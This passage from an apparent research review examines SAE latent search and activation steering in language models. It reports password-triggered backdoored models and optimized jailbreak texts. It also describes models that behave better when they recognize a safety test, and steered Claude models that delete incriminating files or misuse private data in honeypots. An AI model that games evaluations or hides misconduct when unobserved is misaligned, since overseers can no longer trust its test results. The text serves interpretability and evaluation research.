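ADAPT was tested on 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. The main measure, the activation ratio, divides the latent's value on the new text by its highest value on any dataset example. ADAPT produced a higher activation than each of three earlier methods, on 70.4%, 78.6% and 84.0% of the latents respectively. Some of its texts had a ratio above 1, so they activated the latent more than anything in the dataset.

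*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer idea of how far text can push latents beyond their activations in the dataset. Among texts about as predictable as human writing, those found by three versions of an earlier search method activated about 95 to 97% of latents more strongly than the best dataset examples did. The average activation was 3.1 to 3.8 times the dataset maximum, but this figure is less reliable because some dataset examples scored as high as 35 on the same scale, where none should exceed 1.

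The highest value in a dataset is therefore a poor estimate of the highest value that text can produce. This weakens the range check, which may reject values that text outside the dataset would reach. A prompt might have produced some of the out-of-range values that Templeton and colleagues used, even if no prompt could have raised the latent alone.

The texts that ADAPT finds are often on topic but seldom read like normal prose. Three raters, one of them an author of the paper, scored texts for 60 latents from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious match with the dataset examples). ADAPT's texts scored significantly higher than those from an earlier gradient method. Among the earlier method's texts, those with higher activation tended to be easier to interpret (correlation 0.645). Adding a penalty for unlikely text made the earlier method's search less effective without making the results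 clearer.

Search can also correct a latent's label. Graham and colleagues found one latent whose dataset examples suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but it responded more strongly to famous people from the past. Another latent had a misleading published description and mostly fired on the number "1".

Cardoso and colleagues also searched for text that activates two latents at the same token, which directly tests codes like (10, 10) in the two-latent example. In one pair, one latent responded to Marvel films and the other to magnets, and a text containing "Stark magnet" activated both. They could not combine other pairs, perhaps because each latent needed its own specific word in the same place. A combination missing from a dataset may therefore be impossible, or nobody may have had reason to write it.

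### How much a failed search proves

*Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) searches for natural-language prompts that activate the latents for a chosen persona. When such a search succeeds, the prompt itself puts the model in the desired state, so a researcher may not need to edit activations.

If a search finds no text that drives a latent to a chosen value, that is some evidence that the value lies outside the natural range, but not proof, because the search gives only a lower limit on the highest value text can produce. In the ADAPT experiments, the earlier gradient method often reached quite different values from the same starting text, with a median spread of 20% of the dataset maximum. Another run might therefore reach a value slightly above the best result.

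A search for text that triggers a behavior can fail badly even when such text exists. Graham and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers whenever a secret password appeared, then searched for text that caused the wrong answers. The search found a one-word password in about 5% of attempts and never found a longer one. Getting one word of a longer password right changes nothing, so the search has no partial success to build on. A latent that responds only to an exact phrase would cause the same difficulty. If a latent responds gradually, a failed search is stronger evidence that no text activates it.

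Whether a search succeeds also depends on its target. One model gave wrong answers when the text suggested an audit. Searching for text that changed its answers failed, but searching for text that moved its activation along a direction representing the audit succeeded nearly every time. Finding that direction required examples of the trigger.

In principle, we can prove that no text produces certain extreme latent values. Normalization limits what each component can add to the residual stream, so every latent has a maximum that no text can exceed, and any value clamped above it is unreachable. A simple estimate of this maximum would probably be far higher than anything text produces, so it would rule out only the most drastic edits.

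All of these searches target one or two latents. An optimized code sets many, so text that matches a few of them may still differ in the rest and in the dark matter. Testing the whole code requires searching for text that reproduces the complete decoded activation, as in the attempts to invert steered activations.

### Reachable activations far from ordinary text

Text from an unrestricted search is often gibberish, and models represent it differently from normal writing. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, searched for prompts that had nearly the same effect on a model's output as a normal sentence. These prompts used rarer tokens, and simple classifiers could accurately distinguish their activations from those of the normal sentences, even from a few activation entries. *Talking Nonsense* (2024) includes a two-dimensional map of Llama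 2 7B's representations in which optimized gibberish, natural prompts and random tokens form separate clusters, though such maps can distort distances.

SAE codes show a similar separation. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) compared the strongest latents on texts that two search methods had optimized to defeat the safety training of several models. The overlap, measured as the number of latents two texts shared divided by the number that appeared in either, averaged 0.36 between optimized texts but only 0.09 between optimized and random text. If each text has the same number of latents, two optimized texts share about 53% of them, while an optimized text and a random one share about 17%.

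Saiyed and colleagues infer that the attacks converge on a common set of features. But random texts overlapped with each other by 0.33, almost as much as the optimized texts did, so the optimized texts are not unusually alike. The optimized and random texts form two separate groups with little in common. An activation from an optimized text might therefore be typical of optimized text but very unusual for other text.

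The model may still process these unusual activations in much the same way as ordinary ones. Melamed and colleagues zeroed the activation entries that best distinguished optimized prompts from normal ones. In most layers, this disturbed the model's predictions about equally for both kinds of prompt, which suggests that the optimized prompts didn't depend on a distinct pathway. However, they also cite earlier work on two OPT models in which such prompts did trigger distinct pathways.

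If an optimized prompt triggers an unusual computation, whether that computation counts as a hidden pathway depends on which inputs count as natural. For example, some string of gibberish might switch on Liu and Chen's planted units. The resulting computation would still be an artifact in a study of how the model handles ordinary language, but it would be a real risk in a safety test, because a user could type the string.

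## Turning single features up in language models

Unlike the text searches in the last section, steering experiments edit the model's activations directly. In most of them, a researcher picks a latent by its label, turns it up by hand, and checks whether the model's behavior changes as the label would suggest. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues did this in Claude 3 Sonnet by clamping latents to multiples of their highest observed values. When they turned up a latent that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, the model talked about the bridge.

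A few striking examples can't show how reliable the method is. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), a follow-up on the same model, used standard sets of questions to test 29 latents related to social bias and politics.

### The range in which accuracy held

The researchers multiplied each latent's decoder direction by a constant, the steering factor, and added the result to the model's activations both while it read the question and while it answered. They varied the factor from −20 to 20 and measured accuracy on MMLU and on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions. Accuracy held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The range was much the same for all 29 latents, although the researchers tried only nine factors on MMLU, too few to reveal small differences between latents.

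In the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, Durmus and colleagues (2024) asked the model to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and", with and without steering on a latent labelled "gender bias awareness". Without steering, the model offered several completions, some with "he" and some with "she". At a steering factor of 5, it gave one completion with "she" and added a note about the history of nursing. At 12, it ignored the sentence and talked about how few men teach in elementary schools. That last answer is still readable English, so a fluency test alone would have missed much of the damage.

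Damage becomes obvious outside the range from −5 to 5, but activations can stop being typical within it. Most latents are off at most tokens, and subtracting a decoder direction where a latent is off amounts to giving it a negative value, which the encoder never does. Accuracy still held at −5, so the later layers can evidently tolerate some codes that no text produces.

Anthropic acknowledges that adding a direction may create states that are extreme or "ungrammatical" for the model. It suggests trying multiplicative steering, which rescales only latents that are already active, and conditional steering, which changes one latent only when another is on. Both would keep more of the natural pattern of active latents, but multiplicative steering could not introduce a concept absent from the text.

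### Off-target effects, with and without editing

Within the range where accuracy held, some latents had roughly the expected effect. Raising the factor for a "pro-life" latent from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%. Raising the factor for "multiple perspectives and balance" from 0 to 5 lowered a measure of age bias by 17%.

Other effects were harder to foresee. The "gender bias awareness" latent increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%, although it doesn't necessarily fire on text about age. The pro-life latent increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a latent for immigrants taking jobs from native workers changed them by only 3.9%. The researchers had labelled the latents by the text that activates them, and they point out that this doesn't guarantee a matching effect on the output. Guo and colleagues' proof about unobserved directions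 is a more general form of the same point.

Ordinary prompts had unexpected effects similar to those of steering. Durmus and colleagues told the unsteered model to hold various views on abortion and then asked it about immigration. Its answers were anti-immigration 16.3% of the time when the prompt described a generally pro-abortion-rights view, and 51.5% of the time when it described a generally anti-abortion view. The model computed all these activations itself, so it can link the two topics without unnatural activations.

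Prompts were not entirely predictable on their own topic either. The "strongly anti-abortion" prompt produced fewer anti-abortion answers (68%) than the "generally anti-abortion" one (83%). Off-target effects are therefore weak evidence that steering has triggered a hidden pathway. Steering may still have done so, because a latent and a prompt can change the same answers through different computations. The comparison also covers only abortion and immigration, so the link between gender and age bias might still be an artifact.

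### AxBench and the choice of latents

*AxBench* compared single latents with other ways of controlling a model, on a much larger scale. It used 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from the automatically written labels of the models' SAE latents, so each concept had a latent that supposedly matched it.

For each concept, the model followed ten ordinary instructions under steering. A language model rated every response from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read as fluent text (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

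3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the score zero. The researchers tried 14 strengths, scaled to each latent's maximum activation. They picked the best strength using half of the instructions and reported its score on the other half.

| Method | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | Average, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
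| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by label | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen by detection | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.157 |

LoRA trains a small set of added weights, here on examples that express the concept. The difference of means scored significantly higher than the SAE, particularly in the earlier layers. Compared with the SAE concept by concept, it had a win rate of 58.7%, counting ties as half a win.

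For the last row of the table, the researchers picked the latent that best separated text with the concept from text without it, rather than relying on labels. Detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but steering got slightly worse. A latent can therefore detect a concept very well and still be a poor way of producing it.

Increasing the strength always made the model follow instructions less well. In the earlier layers, the concept rating rose at first, but beyond some strength it fell along with instruction following. In the later layers, the concept rating mostly kept rising.

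Jørgensen and Hansen replied in 2026 that better latents with better labels would do much more. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it fired and tested how well this share predicted the tags. They ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts and filtered out latents that scored low on an estimate of their effect on the output. They then kept the 50 best matches and used each tag as the new label for its latent.

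Steering Gemma 2 9B with latents from several of the forums scored about as well as *AxBench*'s LoRA reference. The reference scores were 0.602 and 0.580, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 for SAE latents in the original benchmark. Steering with these latents scored below prompting but well above the difference of means, which supports the claim in the paper's title that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

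### What changed between the two results

The choice of latents explains part of the improvement. Latents that passed the new selection steered better than random ones even when Jørgensen and Hansen judged both by their original labels. Removing the filter for effects on the output made only a modest difference, so most of the benefit seems to come from matching latents to tags. The new SAEs were also sparser, with about 10 active latents, but less sparse SAEs did nearly as well.

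The new labels also made the targets easier. Prompting scored higher with them too, probably because a simple tag makes a clearer prompt than a long automatic description. Easier targets can't fully explain steering's improvement, because on the concept rating alone, steering nearly caught up with prompting.

Jørgensen and Hansen say *AxBench* applied one strength to all latents, while they chose a strength for each. But *AxBench* describes choosing the best strength separately for every concept. Jørgensen and Hansen did search more thoroughly, with 20 strengths and 20 instructions per latent, and they clamped latents instead of adding to them. These changes probably matter less than the choice of latents, because when they used their procedure on 100 random latents with the original labels, the results were largely consistent with those in *AxBench*.

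Scoring doesn't explain the gap either, since both papers combine the same three ratings in the same way. The ratings do contain mistakes. The judge gave a zero for the concept when a latent labelled "training" made the model fill a picture of a house with the word "hypertrophy", a term for muscle growth, and when a "Spain" latent made the model write a code comment in Spanish.

The two results are therefore compatible. A latent with an automatic label often fails to produce the labelled concept, but a carefully selected latent often succeeds, at least in Gemma. The new method didn't steer well on Llama 3.1 8B.

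Neither paper measured whether the steered activations were typical, and a high score doesn't show that they were. The reply clamped each latent to a value between 100 and 575 at every token, including the special token at the start of the text. In real text about a topic, a latent rises on some tokens and falls on others. Even if the clamped value is common at one position, real text is very unlikely to produce it at every position.

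With an "alcohol" latent turned up, the model was asked how to say "good evening" in French. It replied "Bonsoir" and then warned against excessive drinking. The answer scored 1.5. The warning reads like the model's usual advice about alcohol, so the latent may well have worked through an ordinary pathway, but in a context that would not normally call for it. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model.

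### Predicting side effects before steering

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested whether it is possible to predict which latents will steer more cleanly than others, using 300 latents in each of GPT-2 small, Pythia 70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each edit added one decoder direction at the last token, with a multiplier of 1.

Duan measured two properties. *Stability* is how consistently a latent changes the model's next-token scores across contexts. It is the average absolute cosine similarity between the change in each context and the mean change. *Collateral* is the number of latents in a later layer that move by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the effect on the output.

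For a small edit, the change in a later latent j is approximately

Δu_j ≈ α g_j · d

where d is the decoder direction, α is the multiplier, and g_j is the gradient of latent j with respect to the edited activation. A direction that overlaps with many of these gradients will disturb many latents. This suggests that one could predict side effects from the geometry of the dictionary, without steering at all. Duan also used statistics on which latents fire together and how directly each decoder direction affects the output.

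The predictions were moderately good. Their rank correlation with measured stability, taking the sign of the cosine into account, was 0.55 in GPT-2, 0.59 in Pythia, 0.40 in Gemma and 0.45 in Llama. For the number of disturbed latents, the correlations were 0.56, 0.61, 0.38 and 0.63, in the same order. A latent's firing frequency was a much worse predictor on average.

Duan then ranked latents that the predictor had not seen and tested the extremes on new text. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference between the latents predicted to be clean and those predicted to be messy:

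| Model | Stability, clean / messy | Collateral, clean / messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 / 0.538* | 3.49 / 4.01* |
| Pythia 70M | 0.879 / 0.803* | 0.682 / 0.707 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 / 0.214 | 0.433 / 0.450* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 / 0.212 | 0.209 / 0.281* |

Only GPT-2 improved on both measures, and the Gemma result is small. The most useful single predictor also differed between models. In GPT-2 it was how crowded a decoder direction is by its neighbours, and in Llama it was the direct effect on the output, at least for predicting collateral. A screening rule would therefore need refitting for each model and dictionary.

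The low stability in Gemma and Llama matters more for labels than the differences between groups. If all the changes have the same length, a stability of 0.22 means that the changes in two contexts have an average cosine similarity of at most about 0.05. At this strength, the same latent pushes the output in almost unrelated directions in different contexts, which a label that describes one effect can't capture. Larger edits might behave differently, since the main comparison used a single strength. In GPT-2, the stability advantage persisted when Duan halved or doubled the strength, but the collateral advantage weakened at double strength.

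An edit can have low collateral and still produce an unnatural activation. Suppose that whenever text raises latent A, it also raises a later latent B. An edit that raises A and leaves B unchanged has no collateral, but it creates a combination that text never produces. An edit that also raises B would have more collateral but be closer to natural. Predicting side effects is useful for choosing a precise tool, but a more precise edit can produce a less typical activation.

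### Combining several latents

Knowing what each latent does by itself is less useful if its effect changes when latents are combined. Ma and colleagues measure this interaction by fitting a sum of individual effects to the model's responses and reporting the share of variance the sum doesn't explain.

Turning up latents one at a time can miss effects that appear only when they are active together. Suppose a later unit computes ReLU(s − 10), where s is 0 by default and each of two latents adds 8 to it. Either latent alone leaves s below the threshold of 10, so the output stays at 0, but both together produce an output of 6. Across the four possible combinations, the best additive model of the two latents' effects leaves a third of the variance in the output unexplained, while a model that also includes their interaction explains all of it.

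In the 18 main settings, where the researchers removed latents that were already active, the unexplained share of variance was often small. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral 7B, it was about 2%, compared with 12% when they removed random mixtures of the same contributions instead. The SAE's own latents had less unexplained variance than the mixtures in all 18 settings. This fits the evidence from plateaus that later layers respond to some decoder directions as distinct units.

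The MMLU-Pro experiment instead added 1,024 combinations of 16 steering directions published for Llama 3.1 8B. The directions' individual effects left 64% of the variance unexplained, and including pairwise effects reduced this to 39%.

The size of the edit also matters. When the researchers removed only half of each latent's contribution, individual effects became better at ranking the combinations in eight of nine settings. One would expect this from a smooth computation, which is nearly linear close to the starting point.

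None of this distinguishes natural edits from unnatural ones. Non-additive effects don't imply a hidden pathway, because thresholds like the one in the example are part of a network's normal operation. Perfectly additive effects wouldn't rule one out either, because a hidden pathway could be linear.

### When a steered model starts again

Steering can also change an answer in ways that the latent's label doesn't suggest. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday and mathematical topics while turning up an unrelated latent. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B was asked to explain how to calculate probabilities while being steered toward human body positions. It first wrote about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability, with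 a stray reference to Snell's law of optics. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

The researchers tuned the strength for each latent so that first attempts averaged about 30 points. Llama 3.3 70B explicitly started again in 7.4% of its answers, and in 3.8% it started again and improved. Four smaller Llama and Gemma models started again and improved less than 1% of the time. Without steering, no restarts occurred in 7,892 trials.

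Restarts were most common at strengths slightly below the tuned level. Weaker steering seldom drew the model off topic, and stronger steering led to repetitive text that it could not recover from. The judge counted only explicit restarts, so these figures exclude any gradual returns to the topic.

The researchers looked for a cause by comparing latent activity on correct question-answer pairs with activity on shuffled pairs, and found 26 latents that responded differently to the two. Setting all 26 to zero reduced the share of answers with repeated attempts by only 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5%, but removing random latents of similar frequency and strength had no such effect. About half of the 26 were more active on mismatched answers and the rest were less active, so they don't form a simple detector of off-topic text.

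Off-topic words in its own answer are enough to make the model restart, so a restart need not mean that it noticed tampering with its activations. In a control experiment, the researchers gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer and let it continue, so every activation was natural. The model restarted in 7.0 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% under steering, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% under steering. Active steering seems to interfere with restarting and correction.

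The improvement after a restart is harder to explain. With steering still on, continuations scored 8.7 on average with no earlier text and 30.4 after a passage of on-topic text. Text following the model's own corrections scored 54.5. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent on-topic text accounts for only about half of the improvement. But they include only episodes in which the correction succeeded, which may partly explain the 54.5.

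The study's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B came from layer 50, but the researchers added its decoder directions at layer 33 because this worked better. A direction learned at one layer may not mean the same thing 17 layers earlier, so it is more doubtful that these activations resemble natural ones. The restarts don't depend on this mismatch, since steering vectors made from Wikipedia text gave a similar restart rate of 3.6%.

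### Training a model to report steering

A more direct approach is to ask the model whether someone is steering it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to answer. They added a vector for a concept such as "London" at the last token of the prompt, about two thirds of the way through the network. The vectors were average differences in activations between prompts, not SAE latents. On concepts absent from training, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, reported the steering 95.5% of the time and named the concept 71.2% of the time. It gave no false alarms on unedited inputs. Before training, it reported steering 7.9% of the time.

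The model had learned to detect mainly directions close to its training vectors, rather than unnatural activations in general, so its reports are not a general test for optimized codes. The researchers tested Gemma 2 9B on vectors of the same length made by other methods. The detection rate was at least 64% for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 or more to the training vectors, at most 9% for directions below 0.3, and zero for random directions.

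The training data included random vectors as a separate condition, and the trained model rejected 94% of them as not being injected concepts, even though a random vector is hardly more natural than a vector of the same length for "London". A code could therefore decode to a very strange activation that the model would not report because its direction was unfamiliar.

Training also made the models easier to steer. With vectors that pushed Gemma 2 9B toward wrong answers to factual questions, steering succeeded 39.6% of the time after training, up from 14.1%. One reason is that untrained models often produce garbled text under strong steering, while the trained models stay fluent and give the wrong answer. Fluency under steering therefore depends partly on training, which can help later layers handle edited activations without making it possible for any text to produce them.

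### Edited activations and odd prompts

Some models can report that they are being steered without special training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies how this works in Gemma 3 27B. In one experiment, the model is told that a researcher may inject a thought and is then asked whether it detects one. With a concept vector added at layer 37 of 62, the model said yes in about 39% of trials, with no false alarms in the controls.

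The answer depends on a chain of features in the later layers. The added vector activates many features soon after layer 37. These features suppress a smaller group, called gates, which otherwise push the model toward answering "No". Resetting the main gates to their unsteered values reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. The gates are most active without an added vector and weaken as steering gets stronger in either direction, as a detector of unusual activations might.

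However, some of the features that suppress the gates represent ordinary topics. For the concept "granite", they include features for geological terms, which probably also fire on normal text about rocks. The model may therefore be reacting to a topic that doesn't fit the conversation, and an odd prompt could create the same mismatch without any edit.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested that possibility by adding a third condition. They did not steer the activations in this condition, but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. When the only choices were an injected thought or nothing unusual, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B detected real steering better than chance, but they also labelled many of these prompts as injected thoughts.

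The researchers then offered manipulation of the text as a third answer. Llama performed close to chance and mostly chose the injected-thought answer. Qwen was strongly biased toward reporting no intervention. Gemma 3 27B, which had largely succeeded with two choices, failed with three. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models' reports are compatible with general sensitivity to anything irregular and don't show that a model can inspect its own activations.

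A model's report of steering is thus poor evidence that an activation is unnatural, because the odd prompts also produced such reports, and their activations were reachable by definition. The model's failure to distinguish steering from odd prompts isn't evidence that steered activations are natural, either. A one-word answer can discard most of the information in an activation, and the later layers might process the two cases very differently before producing the same word. A classifier trained on later activations from both conditions would show whether they still differ, and the clamping test for hidden pathways could then check whether steering pushes neurons outside the ranges seen with the odd prompts.

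## Steering in safety tests, and what control vectors show

A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. Auditors call this recognition *evaluation awareness*, and some try to remove it by steering. They subtract a vector that represents being tested, then check whether the model misbehaves more. If it does, they may have uncovered how the model behaves in deployment, or they may have disturbed whatever computation kept it from misbehaving.

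The problem became pressing with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. The model often wrote that a scenario looked like a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside testing organization, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

### Fourteen vectors for being tested

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report for the model, describes a steering experiment with ten SAE latents and four contrastive vectors. To find the first four latents, the researchers compared an early training snapshot with the final model on scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, and chose latents that had become much more active. These were labeled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". On the synthetic honeypots, one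 set of these scenarios, the researchers measured latents only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested can't explain the increase there.

The search for the other six latents was less systematic. Some were active when the model wrote about being tested, and some had decoder directions similar to the contrastive vectors. Their labels include "living in a simulation or dream" and "lessons or tests from fate or God".

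The researchers computed each contrastive vector from a single pair of prompts by subtracting one prompt's last-token activation from the other's. In one pair, the prompts described the scenario that followed as fictional or real. In another, they described the assistant as "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" or simply having a conversation.

The researchers then subtracted one vector at a time at every token. They scaled all the latent vectors to the same length, a fixed multiple of the average activation length at that layer. They tuned the strength by hand to get the largest effects without obvious damage, and used a classifier to remove garbled answers.

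### More misbehavior in some tests

In a typical honeypot, the model handles a company's files and has a chance to delete evidence of its own misconduct. These are the results for the final model on three sets of scenarios:

| Scenarios | Answers that mention a test, unsteered | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector |
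| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, every vector made the model mention tests less often, but most produced misaligned actions in at most 5% of answers, where 1% is a single answer. Without steering, the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios, so even with the most effective vector, the new model behaved better than its predecessor.

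The early snapshot was more sensitive to steering. Almost every vector stopped it from mentioning tests at all, and some raised its misbehavior rate on the honeypots above Claude Sonnet 4's. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness explains part of the improvement during training, and that the model also became better behaved in ways that don't depend on that awareness.

The researchers repeated the experiment in longer conversations, where another AI model played the auditor in 50 scenarios. Steering against "fake or suspicious content" or against the fictional-versus-real vector increased several kinds of concerning behavior. The steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue harmful goals of its own.

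In one honeypot test, the model without steering refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test. With the testing-versus-conversation vector subtracted, it deleted them without discussing whether it should, which Anthropic describes as unusual for misbehavior without steering. The edit may have made the model take every available action, or it may have impaired its reasoning. In one of the longer conversations, however, the steered model acknowledged that using some private data would break the rules and then used it. Comparing many steered failures with the early snapshot's unsteered ones would show whether they generally differ.

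### Ten random latents

As a control, the researchers subtracted the vectors of ten random latents, scaled to the same length. This reduced mentions of tests less and produced no misaligned actions on the honeypots. Anthropic takes this as evidence against the idea that any strong enough disturbance makes the model misbehave.

The comparison is useful but small. If one latent in ten could cause misbehavior, a random sample of ten would include no such latent about 35% of the time. The lengths also match only for the SAE latents. The researchers multiplied all the contrastive vectors by the same constant, so their lengths varied. The random latents therefore don't show what a disturbance of each of those lengths would do.

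The target latents were also active on many tokens of these scenarios, while a random latent is probably inactive on most of them. Subtracting a target latent therefore removes something at least partly present, while subtracting a random one mostly pushes an inactive latent below zero. A fairer control would use random latents with similar activity on the same prompts, as McKenzie and colleagues did in their study of models that restart their answers.

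A vector may also combine evaluation awareness with something else that keeps the model well behaved. Anthropic considers this unlikely because the contrastive prompts don't mention good or bad conduct and the latents don't seem to represent ethics. But the "fake or suspicious content" latent also makes the model more likely to write "fraud" and "suspicious", and a real company's emails about hidden payments might activate it too. Subtracting it could then make the model less alert to real wrongdoing, so that the model misbehaves more in the test than it does in deployment.

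### Evidence without editing activations

Anthropic also tested whether the four latents' activity was linked to misaligned answers in unedited activations. The researchers sampled ten answers to each of 100 honeypots from the early snapshot, because the final model gave too few answers that didn't mention a test. Among the sampled answers that didn't mention one, the latents' activity predicted misalignment slightly better than chance, and less well when measured only on the prompts.

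This evidence can't be an artifact of steering, but it is correlational. A scenario that looks more suspicious may also make misbehavior more obviously wrong, which would discourage it whether or not the model suspected a test.

A separate experiment changed only the model's next-token scores:

s = s_new + α(s_new − s_old)

Here s_new comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and s_old from Claude Sonnet 4. Setting α to 1 exaggerates whatever changed between the two models. The exaggerated model mentioned tests more frequently, and often earlier in its answer. This suggests that the newer model leans toward recognizing tests even in some answers that don't mention them.

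In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translated activations from Claude Opus 4.6 into written descriptions. They trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and other methods supported this finding.

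Even an accurate detector of evaluation awareness doesn't show that the awareness affects behavior. *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* reports a direction in Llama 3.1 8B's activations that separated test prompts from deployment prompts with a score of about 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing. According to the title, the direction detects the test but not the sabotage.

### Mixed results in later models

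Steering had a different effect on Claude Opus 4.5. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that Anthropic's vectors again reduced mentions of tests but hardly changed the rate of misbehavior. Hua tentatively suggests that training had made this model rely less on the thought of being tested as a reminder to behave well. Anthropic had stopped training on prompts that resembled its honeypots.

Alternatively, the vectors may have suppressed the model's remarks about tests but not its awareness of them. Hua suggested steering at several layers until the model no longer mentioned tests. Someone replied that steering might also stop the remarks by making the model less willing to say controversial things or less aware of what influences its decisions, while it still recognized tests. Hua expects steering to affect spoken and unspoken awareness together, especially when the vector comes from contrasting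 prompts and not from examples of the model talking about tests.

In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four open models as the models answered questionnaires about risk or performed risky tasks. The directions that changed the answers were largely separate from those that changed the behavior. If evaluation awareness works similarly, a model mentioning tests less often is weak evidence that it has stopped acting on a suspicion that it is being tested.

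A later Claude system card, apparently the one for Opus 4.6, reports that one steering vector did increase misbehavior. In a passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Anthropic states that the steered model misbehaved more than Opus 4.5 did without steering, but less than Sonnet 4.5. The other vectors and the random controls had much smaller effects. This makes the one vector's effect harder to interpret, because it may come from something that the other vectors for the same concept don't share.

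*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) steered several open models toward and away from test awareness and found that the effect on safety varied from model to model, so an auditor can't assume that a result from one model applies to another.

### A vector about a bookshelf

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, replicated the Opus 4.6 steering method on GLM-5, whose weights are public. Its Model Transparency Team added controls that seem irrelevant to testing, such as the difference between placing a book on the bottom shelf and on the top shelf. Smith describes the results in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary.

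The team used a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone and steered at all layers at once. It also tested the model on mathematics and on calling software tools to check that steering had not severely damaged it. The bookshelf vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector contrasting evaluation with deployment.

The effect also depended on the direction. Steering toward the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering toward the top shelf made the model mention tests often and not blackmail anyone. For some vectors, the effect did not grow steadily with steering strength. A single vector could also reduce both mentions of tests and the rate of blackmail among answers that didn't mention a test. If steering were unmasking a badly behaved model, that rate should not fall.

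The team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real evaluation gaming, but wants more work done before anyone relies on them. It also tried two vectors meant to change the model's belief about a test's purpose, such as measuring safety or capability. In preliminary results, these worked at least as well as trying to hide that it was a test.

The bookshelf result seems to be a reason to make more use of unrelated vectors as controls, though Smith's summary treats it as a reason to make less. When a control produces the same effect as the target, it shows that the effect is not specific to the target. Auditors need to test more of these vectors to know how widely their effects vary.

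### How an unrelated vector could have the same effect

One possible reason is that the bookshelf vector overlaps with evaluation awareness. Suppose blackmail depends on how far an activation moves along a unit awareness direction a. A steering vector of length L moves it by cL, where c is the vector's cosine similarity with a. In a space of 5,000 dimensions, |c| is typically about 0.014 for a random vector, so steering with one has very little effect.

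The difference between two sentences' activations lies mostly in directions where natural activations vary, so it is not random in this sense. If a were one of 50 equally important directions of this kind, an unrelated difference would typically have a c of about 0.14. A target vector with a c of 0.3 would then have only about twice the typical effect, and roughly one unrelated vector in 30 would have an effect at least as large.

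In this case, the bookshelf vector would work through evaluation awareness, which fits the finding that it changed blackmail and mentions of tests in opposite directions. But a vector that made the model more or less cautious in general could produce the same pattern. One could test this by removing the part of the bookshelf vector that lies along the evaluation vector, restoring its original length and steering again. If the effect disappeared, the overlap would probably explain it.

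The same problem arises with concepts that are closer in meaning. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) steered GPT-OSS-20b along directions for sycophancy (the tendency to please people) and scheming. Both directions increased evaluation awareness by similar amounts, so the scheming result alone would be poor evidence that scheming is specially linked to evaluation awareness.

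### Comparing target, unrelated and random vectors

An auditor who steers with all three kinds of vector, at equal length, could interpret the results as follows. "Unrelated" means a difference between two ordinary prompts unconnected to testing.

| Target | Unrelated | Random | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
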